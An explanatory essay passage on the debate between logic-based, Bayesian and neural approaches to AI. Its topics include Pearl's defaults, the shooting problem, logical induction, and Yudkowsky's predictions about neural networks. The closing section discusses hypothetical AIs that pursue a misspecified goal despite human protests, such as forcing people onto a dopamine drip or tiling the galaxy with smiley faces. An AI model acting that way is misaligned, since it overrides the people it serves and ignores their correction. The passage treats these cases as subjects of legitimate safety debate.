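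They went wrong in slightly harder cases. *Embracing Causality in Formal Reasoning* (Pearl, 1987) describes a system with the default rule that a child who can read is over seven. When it learns that Joe can recite Shakespeare, it infers that he can read and is therefore over seven, which seems reasonable. If it learns instead that Joe's father is a professor of English, it again infers that Joe can probably read and is therefore over seven. This time the conclusion about his age is wrong, because the father's job explains why Joe can read but isn't evidence that he is over seven.

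Adding "unless his father is a professor of English" to the rule doesn't fix it, Pearl argued, because such exceptions have no end and this one also blocks conclusions that it shouldn't. If a test shows that Joe reads like a ten-year-old, he is probably over seven, whatever his father does. Pearl proposed that the system label each belief as either based on evidence or merely expected, and that it not infer causes from effects that are merely expected. The same precaution would stop the owner of the house, who feels a tremor and therefore expects that the alarm has sounded, from inferring a burglar. The journal version, *Embracing Causality in Default Reasoning* (1988), states this principle, which is close to the opposite of detachment, in a heading: "How Old Beliefs Were Established Determines Which New Beliefs Are Evoked".

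### The shooting problem

Hanks and McDermott (1986), who worked in logic-based AI themselves, exposed the most famous failure of the new logics in *Default Reasoning, Nonmonotonic Logics, and the Frame Problem*. They tested the logics on a story with three events: somebody loads a gun, waits for a while, and then shoots a person who was alive at the start. The question is whether the person is dead afterward.

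To answer, a program has to assume that most facts stay true while other things happen, for example that the gun stays loaded during the wait. Writing a separate axiom for every fact that an event doesn't change would take a huge number of axioms, which is known as the frame problem. McCarthy proposed a general rule that a fact stays true through an event unless it is "abnormal" with respect to that event. He combined this rule with his method of circumscription, which considers only the models with minimal abnormality.

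Hanks and McDermott found two such models. In one, the gun stays loaded and the shot kills the person, so the only abnormality is that the person stops being alive when shot. In the other, the gun becomes unloaded without explanation during the wait, and the person survives. This model also has exactly one abnormality, so the method does not rank one above the other. A conclusion follows only if it is true in both models, so all the program can derive about the person is "alive or dead". Hanks and McDermott got the same result with Reiter's logic and with McDermott's own.

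Hanks and McDermott won a prize for the paper at the AAAI conference of 1986 and published a revised version, *Nonmonotonic logic and temporal projection* (1987). It drew so many replies that Baker and Ginsberg wondered in their own, *Temporal Projection and Explanation*, what another could contribute. Yoav Shoham had already suggested preferring models in which abnormal things happen as late as possible, which gives the right answer because it keeps the gun loaded until the shot. Hanks and McDermott accepted that such repairs worked for this story, but it bothered them that somebody had to know the right answer first and then devise an axiom to produce it. They thought the real theory was in the preference for late abnormalities, and that the circumscription axioms usually ended up as "hopefully harmless decorations".

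A Bayesian network handles this case more easily. Suppose a loaded gun has one chance in 1,000 of becoming unloaded during the wait, and a shot from a loaded gun kills 95 percent of the time. The person then dies with probability 0.999 × 0.95, or about 0.95, and the probability that the gun became unloaded is only 0.001. But the programmer supplied that small number and also drew the arrows forward in time, and drawing them that way has much the same effect as Shoham's preference. Pearl's 1988 book has a section on the problem.

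### How fair is the dismissal?

Yudkowsky is right that probability gives the better answer for problems like the alarm, where one effect has several possible causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which is sympathetic to the logicists, says that by the end of the 1980s probabilistic methods were "clearly preferable in many sorts of applications". Pollock shared the logicists' interest in conclusions that a person may have to withdraw, but in *Defeasible Reasoning* he found AI's accounts of them "epistemologically naïve".

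Yudkowsky is less fair when he treats the whole subject as a clumsy attempt at probability. Some defaults have little to do with uncertainty. If an airline's database lists no direct flight from Detroit to Bologna, it should answer that there isn't one, and withdraw that answer if someone adds one. By convention, the database's list is complete, and telling a traveler that there is a 3 percent chance of a flight wouldn't be useful. People planning an action also ignore possibilities they could do nothing about, even fairly likely ones.

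A Bayesian network needs defaults too. Whoever drew the alarm graph assumed that burglars and earthquakes were the only causes worth naming and let the 0.001 probability cover all the others. If the owner then learns that her son was testing the alarm, the network has no variable for him. Calculating with the old probabilities won't add one, so somebody has to withdraw the assumption and redraw the graph.

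The logicists could also say that they needed more time. *Difficulties with logic approach to AI*, an October 1986 note in McCarthy's files, replies to McDermott's complaint that few interesting inferences are deductions. It points out that people judged by eye that a triangle with equal sides has equal angles before geometry let them deduce it. Other subjects, including probability, became part of deductive mathematics only after years of "painfully slow progress", and it suggests that common-sense physics might be next.

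Some of that progress was made. Poole and Mackworth (2010) teach a short logic program with defaults for a fire alarm. Given a report that people are leaving the building, the program finds two minimal explanations, fire and tampering. If there is also smoke, fire alone explains everything, so the program drops tampering. This is explaining away without probabilities, but without them the program can't determine which explanation is likelier when there is no smoke. Bochman (2023) still counts default logic among the key formalisms of its field and notes its connection with logic programming.

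Pearl did not dismiss the logicists as Yudkowsky does. In 1987 he wrote that his purpose was not to advocate numerical schemes, and that a logic without numbers could get much of their benefit by separating causes from evidence. His 1988 book gives default rules a probabilistic meaning, building on the work of Ernest Adams, who proved the theorem about uncertain premises. In Adams's logic, "if A, then B" means that B is very probable given A. That logic is nonmonotonic, because B can be very probable given A but improbable given A and C. It also satisfies the rules that researchers widely accept as the minimum for any reasonable nonmonotonic logic. Under Adams's reading, "if the alarm sounds, there is a burglar" should never have gone into the example's database, because the probability of a burglar given the alarm was only 37 percent before anyone mentioned an earthquake.

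## What the failure of logic-based AI shows

Pearl and the logicists were arguing about how to build programs. The lay readers Yudkowsky had in mind had drawn a much larger lesson from the same history:

1. Logic-based AI failed to produce general intelligence.
2. Logic-based AI was reason at full strength.
3. Therefore, reason is inadequate for producing intelligence.

Yudkowsky accepts the first premise and uses the hemlock story to reject the second. He tells the builders of such systems that they used the wrong mathematics and "weren't even looking at the interesting parts of the problem".

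The second premise also rests on confusing a program's reasoning with its designers' reasoning. In the sequel, *Logical or Connectionist AI?*, Yudkowsky recounts being told at a conference that Google's Arabic translator was a triumph of chaos over order, because nobody on the team spoke Arabic. He replied that this mattered no more than if the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue were poor chess players. The team had reasoned about the statistics, and the program used them to translate. Similarly, Yudkowsky would use logic to check that the rules of a Bayesian network follow from the axioms of probability, but he wouldn't build the network on top of a logical database.

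### Two designs among many

Yudkowsky begins the sequel by saying that when people hear he works in AI, they ask whether he builds neural networks or expert systems, in the tone of "Are you a good witch or a bad witch?" He blames marketing for this and tells the history of neural networks to show what it left out.

The perceptron of 1957 was an early neural network. It multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs yes if the total is positive. It can't learn to recognize when exactly one of two inputs is on. If the weights are a and b and the constant is c, the total is c when both inputs are off, so c must not be positive. When one input is on, the total is a + c or b + c. Both of these must be positive, so their sum, a + b + 2c, is positive too. When both inputs are on, the total is a + b + c, which is at least as large as a + b + 2c because c is zero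 or less. The perceptron therefore outputs yes when both inputs are on, which is wrong.

Adding layers helps only if the units do more than weighted addition, and for years nobody knew how to train such a network. Backpropagation, which Yudkowsky dates to 1974, solved this. It works backward from the output to calculate how a small change in each weight would change the error, then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Enthusiasts presented neural networks as a revolt against Spock's logic, but this method is calculus, which Yudkowsky considers much deeper mathematics than the syllogism about Socrates.

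They argued that logic had failed, so AI needed its opposite. Yudkowsky calls this the Lemon Glazing Fallacy, because one could equally argue that AI needs lemon glazing, since every failed AI lacked it. The failure of technique 283 is no reason to adopt technique 420 when there may be thousands of others. The argument seems plausible only if there are just two options. One of his counterexamples is a robot that learned to run in about a minute. It used a network of some twenty neurons, each with its own equation, which its builders had copied from biology and understood completely. This network belongs to neither camp, and neither do Bayesian networks.

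Yudkowsky believed that GOFAI would never succeed, even on "a computer the size of the moon". But he says this conclusion follows from his view of intelligence, and that the failure of a thousand earlier systems is not even suggestive evidence for it. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which compares the predictions he and Hanson made, quotes him applying the renaming test to two real programs. After the renaming, Deep Blue would play chess as well as before, while Cyc might still be able to count but could do little else.

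Yudkowsky goes too far in giving the record of failure no weight. By his own Bayesian definition of evidence, the failures count, because failure is more likely if a method can't work. Suppose someone in 1960 gave logic-based AI a 50 percent chance of being workable, and thought a workable method had a 20 percent chance of succeeding by 2008. The failure should lower the 50 percent to 0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5), or 44 percent. If a workable method had a 90 percent chance of succeeding by then, the figure drops to 9 percent. So the strength of the evidence depends on how soon a workable method should have succeeded. The lost probability is shared among all the other methods, so neural networks get only part of it.

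People still tell the story of two camps. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told it in an interview with Yascha Mounk, but he was less critical of logic than Yudkowsky and said that logic "could have worked".

One commenter on the sequel, who remembered the AI of the 1970s and 1980s, defended the division between logic and neural networks. Logicists were exploring many kinds of logic, so logic-based AI wasn't a single design. But they all used discrete mathematics, and "neural network" had become shorthand for the continuous kind. AI researchers of the time neither learned continuous mathematics nor wanted it in their papers, which may be why backpropagation took so long. This correction seems fair, because the division described a real change in the mathematics the field used, even though the two camps weren't the only options.

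Another comment appeared under the name of Marvin Minsky, whose 1969 book with Seymour Papert, *Perceptrons*, had set out the limits of these early networks. The commenter complained that Yudkowsky evidently hadn't read it. The book's theorems concern whether any set of weights would let a network recognize a pattern, so a better way of finding weights refutes none of them. They also cover much more than the two-input example. A network with one layer of units feeding a single output can't tell whether a picture shows one connected object or several, unless one unit receives the whole picture as input or the number of units is exponentially large. Yudkowsky replied that he had never said backpropagation invalidated the book.

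A network with more layers would also need far fewer layers than the picture has points, though the commenter suspected, without a proof, that it would need about as many. The network can first compute which points are neighbors, then which are within two steps of each other, then four, then eight. For a picture with 1,000 points, ten doublings are enough. Each doubling compares about a billion combinations of points, which is a lot of computation but far from exponential.

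### What probability leaves out

In his 1991 article *Logical Versus Analogical or Symbolic Versus Connectionist or Neat Versus Scruffy*, Minsky blames scientific education for making people expect a "simple, compact explanation" of everything, including intelligence. Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for probability may reflect the same expectation.

One reader of *The Nature of Logic* asked whether a logical database is just a Bayesian one in which every probability is 100 percent. It isn't, because probability theory extends only propositional logic, as David Chapman, a former AI researcher, explains in *Probability theory does not extend logic*, a page of his online book *Meaningness*. Propositional logic is the logic of "and", "or" and "not", and it treats each statement as a single unit. If A is "all humans are mortal", B is "Socrates is human" and C is "Socrates is mortal", C doesn't follow from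 A and B in propositional logic, because the letters don't show that A and B are both about humans. First-order logic represents the parts of each statement, and its "all" and "some" make the syllogism work.

People fill the gap by understanding what a formula is about. Chapman's example is P(boojum | snark) = 0.4, which uses two of Lewis Carroll's monsters. Everyone takes it to mean that if a creature is a snark, the same creature has a 40 percent chance of being a boojum. That reading fails for P(grue | cave) = 0.7, because the grue, a monster that eats explorers, is near a person in the cave and is not the cave itself. The formula can't express that relationship. The burglar-alarm network has the same limitation, since it describes one house. For a street of a hundred houses, an engineer would have to draw a hundred burglaries and alarms, all connected to the same earthquake. Only the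 engineer would know that the same rule applies to every house, because the network can't represent it.

Chapman also considers the belief that every vertebrate has exactly one father. Suppose DNA tests make it 99 percent likely that Arthur is Edward's father and 99 percent likely that Harold is, with a 1 percent chance that Arthur and Harold are the same individual. Chapman says that how this should change the general belief is a question outside probability theory. But logic tells us that the general belief is false if Arthur and Harold are both Edward's father and are different individuals. By Adams's theorem, the uncertainty of that conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its three premises, which is 0.03, so the general belief has at most a 3 percent chance of being true. Logic and probability theory work together better here than Chapman allows, though he is right that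 probability theory alone couldn't have answered the question.

Chapman also gives harder cases, such as being 80 percent sure that every snark has a 40 percent chance of being a boojum. Here one probability falls inside the scope of "every" and the other applies to the whole statement. When Chapman wrote, researchers had worked out only restricted systems for such mixtures. He argues mainly against the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who called probability theory "extended logic". Yudkowsky's post makes the smaller claim that Bayesian networks handle effects with several possible causes, and Chapman's objection does not affect that claim.

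### Uncertainty about mathematics

Another gap in probability theory concerns mathematics. In *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, Yuan (2016) asks what the 10^100th digit of pi is. Most people would give each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of one tenth, even though the answer is not random. Uncertainty about what follows from what one already believes is called logical uncertainty.

The ordinary rules of probability don't permit it. They require equivalent statements to have equal probabilities, and given the axioms of arithmetic, every theorem is equivalent to a trivial truth such as 0 = 0. So every theorem must have probability 1, including those nobody has proved yet, and anyone who followed the rules perfectly would already know every digit of pi.

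Mathematicians reason about such questions anyway. About one in ln N of the numbers near a large N are prime, so 29,384,209, the number from the hemlock parable, has a 6 percent chance of being prime. Its last digit rules out 2 and 5 as factors, which raises the chance to about 15 percent. Its digits add up to 37, so it isn't divisible by 3 either, and the chance rises to 22 percent. These changes come from thinking alone, without any new observation of the world.

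In *Logical Induction* (2016), Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a method for this kind of reasoning. They describe it as a stock market. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes each statement as a share worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The price is the method's current probability for the statement. Meanwhile, a separate process slowly produces proofs. The prices count as good if no trading strategy that a computer can run reasonably fast could make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited amount.

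Suppose the market keeps pricing "this digit of pi is a 7" at 20 cents for later and later digits. A trader could sell one share for every digit. If a tenth of the digits are 7s, the trader would pay out 10 cents per share on average and keep the other 10 cents, and its profit would grow without limit. The criterion forbids this, so the price has to settle near 10 cents. For the same reason, market prices come to reflect any other pattern that a fast program could exploit, often long before there is a proof.

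In a comment on Yuan's post, Oscar Cunningham explains how the algorithm finds such prices. It simulates the traders and combines them into a single "trading firm". Every trader has to change its orders smoothly as prices move, so one that buys at 50 cents and sells at 70 must do nothing at some price in between. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that there are prices for all the shares at which the whole firm does nothing, and the algorithm uses those. The result proves that a method exists, but simulating so many traders is far too slow to be practical.

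It also answers part of Chapman's objection. The statements can contain "all" and "some", as in the twin prime conjecture, which says that for every number there is a larger prime p such that p + 2 is also prime. They can also be about the market's own prices. But the market learns from proofs, so it doesn't help with evidence about Edward's father.

Logical induction's guarantees are also about what happens eventually, and nobody can direct the method toward a particular question. David Corfield, a philosopher of mathematics, found it disappointing that the method can't be directed. He imagines a person who is 50 percent sure of a formula for the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off. A friend points out that if the height is zero, the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. If there was a 10 percent chance that the formula was wrong but would still pass this test, the person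 should now be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 83 percent, sure. The friend helped by picking a test that bears on the formula. Yudkowsky had complained that logic doesn't determine which inference to make next, and logical induction doesn't either.

### Yudkowsky's record on neural networks

In the sequel, Yudkowsky wrote that neural networks had also been "failing" for 30 years. The leading AI systems are now based on them. People have since argued about what he was claiming.

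Yudkowsky's defenders say that he was mocking the marketing. He wrote that the 30 years of failure probably didn't justify any conclusion, and he described the running robot with obvious admiration. The AI researcher Alex Turner disagreed and collected other passages from the period. In one, Yudkowsky wrote that a standard neural network resembles biology about as much as a voodoo doll resembles its victim. In his reply to the comment under Minsky's name, he said he was "no fan of neurons". Turner asked whether somebody who expected the method to succeed would have written these things. He also pointed out that the robot's builders understood every neuron, so admiring it didn't show faith in networks that nobody understands.

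The writer Gwern Branwen takes a third view. He says Yudkowsky never denied that neural networks could work, and objected mainly that they were black boxes and would be very hard to make safe. Yudkowsky got the timing wrong, as did Gwern and almost everyone else. In 2008, the best neural network result that even an enthusiast could cite was a win in a contest to recognize handwritten digits.

Yudkowsky's other writing from 2008 supports Gwern's point about the black boxes. In a book chapter on AI risk, he complained that the user of a neural network "has no idea how the neural net is making its decisions". But the rest was more than a mistake about "timing", because Turner's passages express doubt about the method itself. Yudkowsky has since conceded some of this. On Lex Fridman's podcast in 2023, he said he hadn't expected that stacking more layers of transformers, the networks behind today's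 chatbots, would lead to general intelligence. He added that GPT-4 had already gone further than he expected this approach to go, and agreed that his intuition had been wrong. One person recalled him favoring symbolic AI as late as 2015 or 2016, but in January 2026 asked readers to treat that memory as unreliable.

The sequel's argument holds despite this mistake. People who chose neural networks because logic had failed turned out to be right, but for a bad reason. A better reason, which Gwern considers obviously correct, was that human brains are neural networks, so some neural network can be intelligent. Yudkowsky answered that an earthworm's brain is also a neural network, and that sharing one feature with the human brain does not guarantee intelligence. This is true, but it gave no reason to expect neural networks to fail.

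The success of neural networks counts more against Yudkowsky's belief that researchers would have to understand intelligence before they could build it. In his 2023 TED talk, he described modern AI as "giant, inscrutable matrices" that people adjust until they work. The adjustments are mathematical, so this success doesn't support the popular story that reason is inadequate. But the networks' builders needed a theory of how to reduce error, not a theory of thinking. One LessWrong reader replied to similar criticism that Yudkowsky had been writing about how to understand intelligence, and that an AI model which learns arithmetic from text doesn't explain arithmetic. This reply defends his advice to people who want to understand intelligence, but not his expectations about what they could build without understanding it.

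### Does the case for AI danger assume logic?

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, the AI researcher Richard Loosemore applies the criticism of logic-based AI to Yudkowsky's own warnings. Yudkowsky and others warn that an AI told to make people happy might force them all onto a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical associated with pleasure. Loosemore says such stories depend on a "Canonical Logical AI", a logic-based AI that pursues a goal written in the same form as its knowledge. They also depend on a "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility", under which the AI acts on its conclusions however strong the evidence against them. He argues that a superintelligent AI would know its reasoning can go wrong, so it should suspect an error if everyone protested against the drip. Loosemore expects real AI to work by balancing huge numbers of weak constraints, as he thinks human minds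 do, so that no single goal statement could override everything else.

One of Loosemore's examples fits his charge against logical AI badly. He quotes Yudkowsky's story of an AI that fills the galaxy with tiny smiling faces, in which a neural network learns from examples what a smile is. The network goes wrong because the examples didn't show whether a microscopic smiley face counts. Loosemore allows his logical AI to include neural networks, however, so he could reply that the problem is in the part of the system that pursues the goal.

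*Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a reply to Loosemore, argues that Yudkowsky's AI doesn't think it is infallible. It listens to the protests, updates its beliefs and understands that its programmers made a mistake. It carries on because they gave it the goal of making people happy rather than the goal of doing what they wanted. Loosemore responded that ignoring such evidence is exactly what he meant by the doctrine. Another commenter suggested calling it "goal infallibility". Arguments about true happiness are irrelevant to an AI whose goal is to make brain chemistry match some training data, but if its goal is to do what its programmers say, they can convince it that it misunderstood them.

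This answers the charge about logic, because an AI of any design could have accurate beliefs and a bad goal. It doesn't settle whether a real AI would have a fixed goal of this kind. Another commenter objected that this depends on how people build it. Loosemore granted that some planning systems would behave as Yudkowsky fears, but he thought an AI that judged its plans so badly would never learn enough to be dangerous. A chess program is a small counterexample, since it can beat its programmers without taking their wishes into account. But it only has to be good at chess, and Loosemore was talking about an AI that has to understand people well enough to outwit them.
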